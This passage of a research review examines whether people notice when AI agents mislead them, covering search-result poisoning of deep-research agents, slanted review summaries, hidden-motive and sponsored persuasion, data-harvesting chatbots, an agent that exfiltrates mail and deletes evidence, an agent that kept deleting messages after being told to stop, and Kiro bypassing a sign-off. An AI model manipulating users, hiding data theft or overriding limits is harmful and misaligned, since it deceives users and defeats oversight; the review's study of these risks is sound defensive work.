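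The order of events probably made people less careful. By the last round, participants had received mostly correct answers for two rounds and had learned to rely on the assistant. In the group whose assistant stayed helpful, the share of answers that relied on it alone rose from 22% to 42% for short videos and from 37% to 59% for long ones. Møller and colleagues say that their result reflects trust built up beforehand, and participants might have checked more if the assistant had been wrong from the start. Real tampering could well follow the same order, though, since a tool may work properly for months before someone alters it.

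Checking was easy in this experiment. The source was on the same screen, participants knew it contained the answer, and the short videos lasted less than a minute. Most people still did not look. Making a source available is evidently not enough to make people use it, at least when they are paid participants with no personal stake in the Louvre robbery.

### False information that comes through a search tool

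The videos in that experiment were accurate, so anyone who watched them could find the truth, but an agent's sources may contain the falsehood. A deep-research agent breaks a question into smaller ones, sends queries to a search tool, and writes a report citing the pages it gets back. If one of those pages contains a false claim, the agent may repeat it in its own words, with a citation. This can happen even when the search tool works correctly, and without anyone needing access to the agent.

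Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured how often this happens. They simulated adding a short comment to a public discussion page to promote something that does not exist, and ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents. They altered no live websites. One agent, asked for Mexican food near Austin, described a fictitious restaurant as "highly recommended", alongside several real ones. In another case, highlighted in Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend*, an agent's report presented an invented cryptocurrency called BananaCoin as an emerging long-term investment.

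When the agent's search returned the altered page, a comment of about 13 words put the invented name into 38% to 51% of reports, depending on the agent. That range is widely quoted, but across all runs the name appeared in 22% to 37% of reports. The agents readily repeated fake roadside-assistance services but repeated fake cryptocurrencies much less often.

After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of an online forum about medical supplements said that people were already trying to plant such material there. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of the reports mentioned a compound that does not exist. They did not attack commercial products, because that would have meant publishing false material on the open web. Those products may differ widely in how exposed they are. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations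 in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% (three of 748) in reports from OpenAI's equivalent.

Automated checks did not reliably catch the planted text. The planted comments were more fluent than genuine posts, so a filter for unnatural wording would have removed real people's posts first. Comparing finished reports did not help either, because an altered report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled one another. Excluding all user-generated pages blocked the attack, but it also removed first-hand accounts from real customers.

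Nobody in this study read the reports, so it doesn't measure how often people notice false information. People might catch what the filters missed, because a filter compares patterns in text, whereas a reader in Austin might know the local restaurants, or look for the recommended one on a map and find no address. But the results show that a reader would get little help from the report itself, since the false recommendation appears among true ones written in the same style.

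The citation may make matters worse. A participant in the video experiment who went back to the source found that the assistant was wrong, but a reader who follows the citation for the fictitious restaurant finds a comment that really does recommend it. Because the agent has reported its source accurately, the reader has to question whether an anonymous comment is good enough evidence or look for the restaurant elsewhere. Many readers may not check that far. Møller and colleagues cite an experiment by Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral (2025) in which links and citations increased people's trust in AI search results even when the citations were wrong or invented.

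### Trust, suspicion and being misled

Work on conspiracy theories suggests that people can come to trust AI more after it misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue either for or against conspiracy theories, with permission to lie. The models both raised and lowered belief substantially. Participants whose model promoted a conspiracy rated it as more informative and more collaborative than did those whose model argued against one, and they reported greater trust in AI afterwards. Perhaps an assistant that argues against an intriguing theory is less pleasant to talk to. Later corrections reversed the change in belief.

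Jones and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which people have good reason to distrust an assistant. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. Depending on the student's group, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. After each conversation, the student learned the correct answer. In the fifth, the model always argued against the student's original answer, which was correct for about half of the students.

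The students learned from experience, but not enough. In the last conversation, 95% of those whose assistant had always been right adopted its answer, and the rate was 96% when that answer was false. Among students who had just seen their assistant get all four questions wrong, 61% still adopted its answer. The researchers had deliberately ended on a question about which each student felt unsure, and they estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The assistant's answer therefore still influenced students, but that influence explains only part of the 61%.

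The conversations also made students much more confident, even though the assistant was wrong about half the time. Their average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. This effect on confidence was stronger than in the video experiment, where false answers merely failed to lower it.

Students' suspicion matched the assistant's record more closely than their behaviour did. In the exit survey, they rated how often the assistant had been wrong on a seven-point scale, giving an average of 3.0 to the one that had always been right in the first four conversations and 5.6 to the one that had always been wrong. But they could not tell why it was wrong, and rated honest errors (5.7) and instructions to mislead (5.9) nearly the same as explanations. They answered these questions after learning the last correct answer, so some may have become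 suspicious only then. However, the students with the always-wrong assistant had all seen four wrong answers in a row before the conversation in which most of them changed their minds.

People did not learn even this much when they weren't told the correct answers. Jones and colleagues report that, across their four experiments, participants with feedback adopted the advice of a consistently correct assistant 67% of the time and that of a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. (The 21% is well below the 61% in the first experiment, probably because some later experiments ended on a question that participants felt sure about.) Without feedback, the rates were 38% for the correct assistant and 48% for the wrong one. TripAgent users usually get no feedback either, because after taking the QuickRide they have no occasion to find out what MetroHail would have charged.

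## Do people notice slanted summaries and recommendations?

TripAgent's users could have looked up MetroHail's real fare. A slanted summary may contain no false statement that a reader could catch this way, but its omissions, order and emphasis can still change what the reader chooses.

### Two kettles and six reviews

Suppose a user asks an agent to read the reviews of two kettles, which cost the same, and recommend one. These reviews are invented:

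| Kettle | Stars | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Arden | 2 | Boils in two minutes. The lid began to leak after four months. |
| Arden | 2 | Beautiful and very fast, but it leaked in month five and the refund took weeks. |
| Arden | 5 | Fast, looks great, no complaints after a year. |
| Brook | 5 | Slow, but it's three years old and still works perfectly. |
| Brook | 4 | Plain. Does its job every day. |
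| Brook | 4 | Takes four minutes and is a bit noisy. I've dropped it twice and it's fine. |

The Brook looks like the safer purchase. Two of the three Arden buyers had a leak within five months, and the Arden averages 3.0 stars against the Brook's 4.3. But an agent with a hidden reason to sell the Arden could write this:

> All three Arden buyers say it boils quickly, and two admire its looks. One has had no complaints after a year, though another waited weeks for a refund. The Brook is sturdy, but buyers find it slow, plain and a bit noisy. The Arden is the better choice if you want a quick, attractive kettle.

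The reviews support every statement in the summary, but it opens with the Arden's best feature and spends more words on the Brook's faults than on its durability. The remark about the refund is especially misleading because it makes the summary look balanced but leaves out why the buyer wanted the money back.

To detect the slant, a reader would need to see how often each point came up and which points the summary dropped:

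| Point | Reviews | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Arden boils quickly | 3 of 3 | Yes, first |
| Arden looks good | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Arden leaked within five months | 2 of 3 | No |
| Arden refund took weeks | 1 of 3 | Yes, without the reason |
| Brook is slow | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Brook is plain | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Brook is noisy | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Brook has lasted or survived drops | 2 of 3 | One word, "sturdy" |

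Making this table means reading all the reviews, which takes less than a minute here but would take hours with 600 reviews. Links to the sources would not help much, since each one would lead to a review that supports the sentence beside it. A quicker check is to compare the kettles' average ratings and read a few of the lowest-rated reviews for each.

As with the false fare, a single case can't establish an aim, since a careless summary might also drop the leaks.

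### When models change the tone of a review

Language models also change the tone of what they summarise without being asked. This could affect many people. Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, cite a survey in which 58% of American adults said they refer to AI-generated summaries when searching online.

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models change the tone of a text when they summarise it. They had models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 transcripts of news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every original and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in 26.42% of cases, which the researchers counted as changes of framing. Averaging the rates they published for each of the six models gives about 22% for the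 reviews and 30% for the interviews.

They also tested for an effect of order by dividing each text into thirds and scoring how closely the summary resembled each third. About 10% of summaries favoured the opening, meaning that their similarity score was more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle third. If a buyer praises a product first and describes its faults later, such a summary may leave out some of the faults.

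A summary can get a different sentiment label from the original review without distorting it. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives the example of a long review of a Samsung tablet. The buyer likes the apps and the speed, complains about the storage, and ends by returning the tablet. The model's summary includes the return and most of the complaints but omits the remark that the buyer still enjoys the tablet most of the time. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. Many people would still call the summary fair, because the buyer is returning the tablet.

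One of the paper's peer reviewers raised this objection, arguing that a shift in emphasis can be reasonable editorial judgment and asking how human summarisers would compare. In their published reply, Alessa and colleagues said that a summary should preserve the original writer's judgment, but agreed that their study did not establish whether models do better or worse than people. Some of the changes may also be labelling errors. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the buyers' own star ratings for 92% of the reviews. If it mislabels 8% of texts, independently for originals and summaries, about 15% of pairs would contain one wrong label. The 26.42% therefore measures how often the labels changed, not how often a summary misled anyone.

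The researchers then tested whether a change of tone affects what people buy. They recruited 70 people and selected examples in which the framing had changed drastically, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. Participants read either the original reviews, which were neutral or negative, or a model's summaries, which were wrongly positive. They chose the product in about 84% of cases after reading the summary and 52% after reading the original. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

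The paper's abstract describes this as people being "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the gap in percentage points. In relative terms, people were about 62% more likely to choose the product. The reported test statistic (χ² = 78) implies roughly 660 choices, or nine or ten per person. If the test treated these choices as independent, it overstated the certainty of the result, although a gap this large would probably still be statistically significant under a stricter test.

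The experiment shows the effect of wrongly enthusiastic summaries, which are unusual. The earlier version of the paper breaks down the changes for four of the models, and only about 4% of their review summaries moved from neutral or negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, so these models toned praise down more often than they added it. The university's claim that customers are more likely to buy after reading a chatbot's summary is therefore too broad. The experiment also had no third group reading accurate summaries, so it can't separate the effect of the tone from the effect of having a shorter text to read.

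ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* adds that participants were choosing between two manufacturers and did not know which review's framing had changed. Neither the reply to the study's reviewers nor the university's account mentions asking participants whether they noticed a slant. So the study shows that a slanted summary can change a choice, but it does not measure how often people notice the slant.

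### An assistant with a hidden motive

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* comes closer to measuring whether people notice manipulation. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants, all running on GPT-4o. The researchers call them agents, but they only gave advice in conversation and didn't carry out tasks with tools. The neutral assistant was instructed to help the user without bias. The second had a hidden objective of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same objective and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

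Participants received either three financial scenarios or three emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, they chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication or an online clothes shop for an imaginary user with a stated budget. In the emotional scenarios, they decided how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend or criticism at work. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that probably did not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. Participants rated all four options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

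The manipulative assistants received 100 points for the hidden target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. All three assistants also had information about the participant's personality from a questionnaire.

| Result | Neutral | Hidden motive | Hidden motive and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
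| Financial: found the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Financial: mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional: found the assistant helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Emotional: mentioned an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The first row uses figures from the article's results section. The abstract gives different rates of harmful financial choices, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the one that had a hidden motive. The hidden motive increased these choices by 33 percentage points in the results section's figures and 26 in the abstract's, so the conclusion is the same.

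The rows on ulterior motives are the most relevant. The researchers counted how many people mentioned such motives in open comments at the end, without being asked about them. The counts here are inferred from the percentages, which fit groups of 37 to 41 people. In the financial scenarios, 5 of 38 people mentioned an ulterior motive when the assistant had one, and 11 of 38 did when it also had the list of tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the counts were 3 of 37 and 4 of 41. In total, 23 of the 154 people with a manipulative assistant (15%) mentioned a motive, compared with one of the 79 people with a neutral assistant (1.3%).

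The neutral group therefore gives a rough false alarm rate. If each comment counts as a report of manipulation, d′ is about 1.2, though this estimate is imprecise because there was only one false alarm. Most people voiced no suspicion, but those who did were seldom wrong. The 15% probably also understates suspicion, because some people may have had doubts but written about something else.

Sabour and colleagues take the helpfulness ratings as further evidence that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. This is weak evidence, because a shopper can find a salesperson helpful while knowing the salesperson earns a commission. The assistants' ratings also differed more than the researchers suggest. In the financial scenarios, about one person in 40 did not find the neutral assistant helpful, compared with about eight in 38 for the assistant with tactics.

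The list of tactics did not lead more people to harmful options, but in the financial scenarios, more of the people who faced it mentioned a motive (11, compared with 5). This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the tactics made the assistant's manipulation easier to detect without making it more effective, so an operator who wanted to influence customers without being noticed would do better to leave them out.

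The assistant with tactics rarely fabricated information, doing so in 3.9% of its responses in financial conversations and 1.9% in emotional ones. It relied much more on making the user feel good (29.8% and 45.8%) and diverting attention (23.1% and 14.4%). Checking its factual claims would therefore have exposed only a small part of its manipulation.

People mentioned motives more often in the financial scenarios (16 of 76) than in the emotional ones (7 of 78). Perhaps they expect shopping advice to benefit a seller but don't see why anyone would profit from bad advice about a friend. As in HAT-Lab, the participants were deciding for someone else and had nothing of their own at stake.

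### Recommendations with a sponsor

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people each chose an e-book to receive. Some used an ordinary search engine, while others talked to an agent running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

With the search engine, where sponsorship affected only the placement of the books, people chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. With agents instructed to persuade, they chose one 61.2% of the time. Books were marked as sponsored at random, so the sponsored ones were on average no better than the rest, and an agent had to find something attractive to say about whichever books were marked.

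The vast majority of participants did not detect any steering. Labelling books as "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect. When the researchers told the model to conceal its intent, detection accuracy fell below 10%, close to the 8.6% noticing rate in HAT-Lab, although the two studies asked about different things. This study is also the best evidence that people miss slanted recommendations from recent models, because the slant affected a real choice and the researchers measured detection as well as persuasion. However, the stakes were low, since a poorly chosen free e-book does little harm.

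An assistant can also slant its answers towards what the user already thinks. Researchers at the University of Florida found that subtle adaptation to a user's views can make an AI seem more authentic. A user who has complained about noisy appliances might trust the kettle summary more because it mentions the Brook's noise, even though it hides the Arden's leaks. But a rating of authenticity doesn't measure whether users noticed that the assistant was adapting to them.

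Slant can influence political views too. In two experiments reported in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, participants talked freely with a liberal, a conservative or an unbiased model. Those with a partisan model were more likely to adopt opinions and make decisions that matched its bias. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, a PsyPost article on research by Yale University sociologist Daniel Karell and his colleagues, reports that just looking up historical events with a chatbot can also shift political beliefs.

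### How persuasive newer models are

The hidden-motive trial used GPT-4o, and later models are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The systems included ChatGPT-4o and several newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The discussions lasted a median of 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, AI shifted agreement by about 14 points, while randomly chosen members of the public shifted it by 4.7. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted it by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and preparing for about eight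 hours. After training against the AI that had beaten them, they shifted it by 9.7. In a separate experiment on charity, AI raised donations by 21 pence out of a possible pound, while professional fundraisers raised them by less than 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

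A large number of claims makes slant harder to detect. At one minute per claim, checking 37 claims would take more than twice as long as the conversation and would not reveal what the AI had left out. Participants also had little sense of when their partner was inaccurate. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether they felt that the partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05).

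An AI that persuades people has not necessarily hidden its motive. Someone who spends 14 minutes hearing arguments for a policy may find them convincing and still know which side the other party is on. An assistant may also hide its motive completely without changing anyone's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people moved and whether they sensed falsehoods, but neither measure shows how many would notice a hidden sponsor. To measure persuasion and concealment separately, researchers could give the same model the same goal in every conversation and disclose that goal to half of the users. The difference in attitudes between the two groups would show how much the model's influence depends on secrecy, and how often the uninformed users suspected the goal would show how well it was hidden.

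The influence also fades. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. This should ease worries that a single conversation could permanently change a voter's mind, but it is less reassuring for someone buying a kettle, who may order it a minute after reading the summary.

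## Do people notice requests for sensitive data?

Manipulation can also affect what users disclose. When an agent asks for a phone number or access to a bank account, the user can notice the request and refuse, hesitate or lie. Experiments suggest that people often sense when a request is excessive, although many comply anyway. But an agent already connected to the user's mailbox can send private data elsewhere without asking, so the user has no request to notice.

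### Chatbots that asked for personal information

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots designed to collect personal data. They randomly assigned 502 people from Prolific to one of 12 chatbots, one for each combination of four strategies and three models. Participants could talk about anything, and the researchers told them beforehand only that the study concerned their experience of the conversation.

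The benign chatbot had no instruction to collect anything. The direct chatbot asked openly for personal information throughout the conversation, while the benefit-first chatbot was supposed to answer the user's question before asking. The reciprocal chatbot also answered first, and it expressed sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. Software then counted the personal details in each conversation. Age, hobbies and country were the most common, and health and income came up less often.

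| Strategy | Personal data obtained | Perceived privacy risk | Trust | Self-reported false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Least | Lower than direct and benefit-first | Baseline | Few |
| Reciprocal | More than benign | Lower than direct and benefit-first | No reliable difference from benign | Few |
| Benefit-first | Most (tied) | High | Lower than benign | More |
| Direct | Most (tied) | High | Lower than benign and reciprocal | More |

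The direct and benefit-first chatbots got the most data, but participants found them intrusive. They thought these chatbots asked for too much, and that their questions were less relevant and less justified. One person felt "like I was being interrogated". Another gave the name Josh but added that it was fictitious, for safety. The two strategies may have produced similar results because the direct chatbot often answered the user's question first too, though it wasn't instructed to. The reciprocal chatbot got less data, but participants trusted it about as much as the benign one and were no more likely to report lying to it.

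The reciprocal chatbot collected less data than either of the other malicious types, although the article's abstract calls social strategies "the most effective". Zhan and colleagues consider it the most dangerous because it aroused less suspicion and received more truthful answers. To test truthfulness, they took a sample of people who had admitted giving false data and compared their conversations with Prolific's records. They confirmed false details for 40 people, of whom 33 had talked to a direct or benefit-first chatbot, four to a reciprocal one and three to a benign one.

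However, the researchers did not count how many true details each type of chatbot obtained. The direct chatbot may still have collected more of them, because someone who gives a false name can still give their real age, job and city.

Participants seem to have judged the requests by their relevance rather than their number. All three malicious types asked for personal data about equally often, but the reciprocal chatbot's questions followed from what the user had just told it. By contrast, one participant who wanted a benefit-first chatbot's advice on changing jobs expected questions about their skills, but it asked for their name and age. Requests that seem relevant could be a problem for users of agents, although the experiment did not test this. Booking a flight requires a full name, a date of birth and perhaps a passport number, so a compromised travel-booking agent could ask for all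 three without seeming off topic.

Zhan and colleagues also report that over 90% of people who used a malicious chatbot disclosed personal data, compared with 24% of people who received a form. The 90% covers only two of the nine malicious chatbots, chosen because they had been the most successful. These were the benefit-first and reciprocal chatbots on the largest model, where 39 of 40 people and 40 of 43 disclosed something. The form invited 50 separately recruited people to share details in return for a more personalised chat. Twelve did so, and the three who completed every field all gave false information.

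Revealing a single detail counted as disclosure, and a chatbot could ask many times while the form asked only once. The figures therefore show that people reveal more in conversation than on a form, but they don't establish that nine in ten failed to notice what the chatbot was doing.

Nobody asked participants in this study whether the chatbot had a hidden purpose, so it has no noticing rate comparable to HAT-Lab's. The closest measure is how often people expressed discomfort with the questions, which happened in 33.6% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the benefit-first one. No one reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, though a few people found its stories artificial and one asked why an AI needed the information. The ratings of risk and trust are weaker evidence of what people noticed at the time, because participants gave them after the conversation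 and the questionnaire itself may have raised doubts.

The chatbots also differed from today's agents in that they ran on small open models from around 2024 (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3), had no tools and did not help with a work task. The largest model obtained the most data. Participants thought it asked for too much, but did not rate it as riskier or less trustworthy than the smaller ones. A more capable model might avoid even that complaint by spacing out its questions better.

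### Permission requests during a task

An agent in the middle of a task is more likely to ask for access to data than to ask about someone's hobbies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised a scripted assistant through an imaginary day of e-mail, appointments and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them. Two of those seven involved private data. The assistant would have read the user's recent bank transactions, to help with the trip budget, and the user's private messages.

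In one group, 34 participants approved or refused each action. Twelve of them (35%) let the assistant read the transactions, and 12 let it read the messages. In a second group, where an automatic reviewer had already approved eight of the necessary actions, the rates were 41% and 43%.

A third group set rules in advance for each kind of action. Among those who had chosen to decide about private data case by case, 65% approved access to the transactions and 74% approved access to the messages. These figures exaggerate the difference between the groups because they leave out ten of the group's 35 members, who had blocked all access to private data and never saw the requests. Two others had allowed access in advance. Across the whole group, the assistant could read the transactions of 17 people (49%) and the messages of 19 (54%).

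The participants who decided on every action were fairly good overall at telling unnecessary actions from necessary ones. They refused 60% of the unnecessary actions but only 6% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. This is higher than the 1.26 in the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, whose agent proposed malicious actions. But none of the necessary actions in Yan's experiment involved private data. Someone who refused to let the assistant read their messages may have recognised that the task didn't require it, or may never let any software read them.

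Approval is just as hard to interpret. Reading bank transactions could help with a travel budget, so some participants may have noticed that the request went beyond the task but considered it worthwhile. They also had little to lose, since the bank account was imaginary. The assistant was overeager rather than hostile, but an attacker could offer the same justification. Yan tested requests for access, not for passwords or documents, and the counts for single actions come from small groups and an exploratory analysis. A substantial minority approved unnecessary requests even when they were clearly described, but the counts do not show how many of those people were fooled.

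Users can't decide whether to refuse a request from the type of data alone. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked people to imagine training a future personal assistant and to decide which data it could share with which app. According to a summary in *PrivacySIM* (2026), the 203 American participants approved the same type of data, such as location, for one app or purpose and refused it for another. Few requests received the same verdict from everyone. These are stated preferences from people who had first answered questions about privacy, which tends to make people more cautious. Still, they suggest that a rule such as refusing any request for location would not suit most users. Users have to know whether the task requires the data, as a taxi booking requires location and a recipe search does not.

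### Private details in a visible draft

Some agents disclose data in a message that the user can read before it goes out, though nobody asks the user for the data. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), 300 people used invented personal data to write a message, such as a reply to their mother's question about work. They then saw an agent's draft of the same message.

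Every draft included details that did not belong in it. In one scenario, the agent told the user's mother about confidential company business. In another, it helped a friend with a job application by revealing another candidate's traumatic experience. Participants said which draft they preferred, or that both were good, before the researchers mentioned privacy.

Almost half of participants (48%) preferred the agent's draft or liked both. The researchers then listed the leaked details and asked each participant how harmful sharing them would be. On average, participants' own drafts included 15.7% of the details they considered harmful to share. The messages they chose included 55.0% of those details, or 38.4% if only a clear preference for the agent's draft counts as accepting it.

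Eighty-five people (28%) rejected the agent's draft and gave privacy as a reason. Most of the others who rejected it did so for other reasons, such as its tone, and avoided the leak by chance. The 28% is about three times HAT-Lab's noticing rate, but these participants had an easier task because the leak was in a short message and they had just written their own version to compare it with. Zhang, Guo and Li acknowledge that writing a draft first may have made people more attentive than they would be with a real agent.

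Other features of the study may exaggerate the problem. Participants judged the harm only after the researchers had pointed out each detail, who would receive it and whom it might affect, so some may have called details harmful that would not otherwise have troubled them. The drafts came from older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers also selected scenarios in which the agent had leaked every sensitive detail, so the results describe how people react to leaks and don't measure how often agents cause them.

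### Transfers without a request

In two of HAT-Lab's scenarios, private data leak during the task without anyone asking the user for them. In the SecretaryAgent scenario, the agent copies information about the user's heart surgery from a medical appointment into the special requirements field of a flight booking.

The detail about the surgery is true, and it looks normal in that field because some passengers do need to tell an airline about a medical condition. It is still a leak under contextual integrity, the theory Zhang, Guo and Li use, which treats a disclosure as a leak if it breaks the norms of the context. A clinic needs to know about the surgery, but the passenger should decide whether to tell the airline. To catch the mistake, the user would have to check a field they never asked the agent to fill in, while thinking mainly about dates and fares.

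The other is MailAgent. Li and colleagues describe an attack in which the agent collects personal information from the user's other e-mails, sends it to the attacker in a reply, and then deletes the evidence, so the user finds an inbox with its ordinary messages answered. The table compares the signs a user could notice in these leaks with those in the earlier cases.

| Case | Does anyone ask the user? | Where could the user see the leak? | What remains afterwards? |
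|---|---|---|---|
| Direct chatbot | Yes, repeatedly | In their own answers | The conversation |
| Bank transactions | Yes, once | In the permission request | At best, a record of the approval |
| Draft to the user's mother | Only to choose a draft | In the draft | The sent message |
| SecretaryAgent | No | In one field of the booking | The booking |
| MailAgent | No | Briefly in the mailbox, if at all | Nothing in the mailbox |

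Being alert to requests for sensitive data can't protect MailAgent's user. The only relevant request was probably to connect the mailbox, perhaps months earlier, and it was reasonable to agree because an agent can't answer e-mail that it can't read. The user also can't protect themselves by lying, as many people did with the direct chatbot, because the agent reads their real name, address and appointments from the mailbox.

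General suspicion doesn't help either if the screen looks the same after a theft as after an ordinary session. People will report a problem equally often after both, so their d′ will be zero. Some of HAT-Lab's users may have seen a message disappear, but even with pop-up alerts they noticed something unusual in only 15% of attempts.

Deleting the messages also hides the theft from users who become suspicious later. A user who searches the sent folder the next day will find no reply to the attacker. They would need a record that the agent could not alter, such as a log kept by the mail provider. The interviews and survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that even software practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can see, and that they want to be able to work out afterwards what happened. MailAgent's users could not see the theft happen or reconstruct it from their mailbox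 afterwards.

An outsider may also get sensitive data by asking the agent. In a test described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent gave someone other than its owner e-mails that contained the owner's unredacted Social Security and bank account numbers. The owner and his data were fictional. The outsider had asked for the e-mails, not the numbers. A careful person might have questioned the request, but it went to the agent instead of the owner.

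Users could tell an agent to check with them before it does anything important, but the agent may not comply. Yan cites a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her real inbox, although she had told it to confirm first, and continued after she told it to stop.

A stronger safeguard is to have software outside the model ask the user for permission. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) presents a system called GAAP, which intercepts an agent's requests to outside services and checks whether they would disclose private data. If the user has set no rule for a disclosure, GAAP asks for permission before letting the request through. With such a system, MailAgent's user would be asked whether to send personal data to a stranger. SecretaryAgent's user might still not be asked, because GAAP treats whatever the user types into a request as public, and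 the user may have mentioned the surgery in the chat. Users can also give the wrong answer when asked, as Yan's participants may have done when they let the assistant read their bank transactions.

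## Whom do users blame: the agent, the tool or themselves?

No published study appears to have asked users who discovered that an agent had misled them to divide the blame among the agent, its tools and themselves. Li and colleagues asked HAT-Lab's participants how serious the attacks were and how the session had changed their trust in agents, but they do not list blame among their measures. In the closest result, from Jones and colleagues, students who had just received false answers from a chatbot thought honest error was about as likely an explanation as an instruction to mislead.

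The remaining evidence is indirect, because it comes from people who judged written stories, read sample conversations or used websites themselves. It suggests that how much people blame a user depends a good deal on who else they can blame.

### Cause, blame and liability

Asking who is to blame can mean asking what caused the harm, who acted wrongly or who has to pay. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the answers could differ. Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

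The agent's action and the access rights that made it possible both caused the outage. Moral blame depends on what people knew and could have prevented. An engineer who didn't know that the agent would inherit those rights would deserve less blame than a manager who had ignored a warning. Legal liability is a separate matter, since Amazon might owe its customers compensation under a contract even if nobody there had behaved badly.

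The answers can also differ for a misled user. Suppose criminals alter a ride company's tool without the company's knowledge, and nobody can find them. The tool is a cause of the false fare and the criminals are morally to blame, but the user may have to seek a refund from the operator.

### Judging an agent in a story

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge a fictional bank theft. A user tells a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides on its own to hack into hundreds of bank accounts. In the first study, 50 people rated how far the user and the AI had each caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without the user and without the AI.

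On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78.4 out of 100 and Brown's at 45. They also rated the AI higher as a cause, at 80.4 compared with 42.2 for Brown. Participants rated each party separately, so they could have given both 100. In their explanations, they most often mentioned intention and foreseeability (26% of responses), the AI's autonomy (20%) and a broken norm (18%).

Later studies changed who decided what. The study in the second row of the table nearly repeats the first one with new participants, and its result is similar.

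| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 47 | 87 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 74 | 50 |
| AI decides both to seek money and to hack | 73 | 49 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 26 | 94 |

When Brown ordered the hacking, participants recognised that the AI had contributed to the theft but mostly blamed him. They rated him 20 points above the AI as a cause and 39 points above it for blame, although they thought that the theft depended about equally on both.

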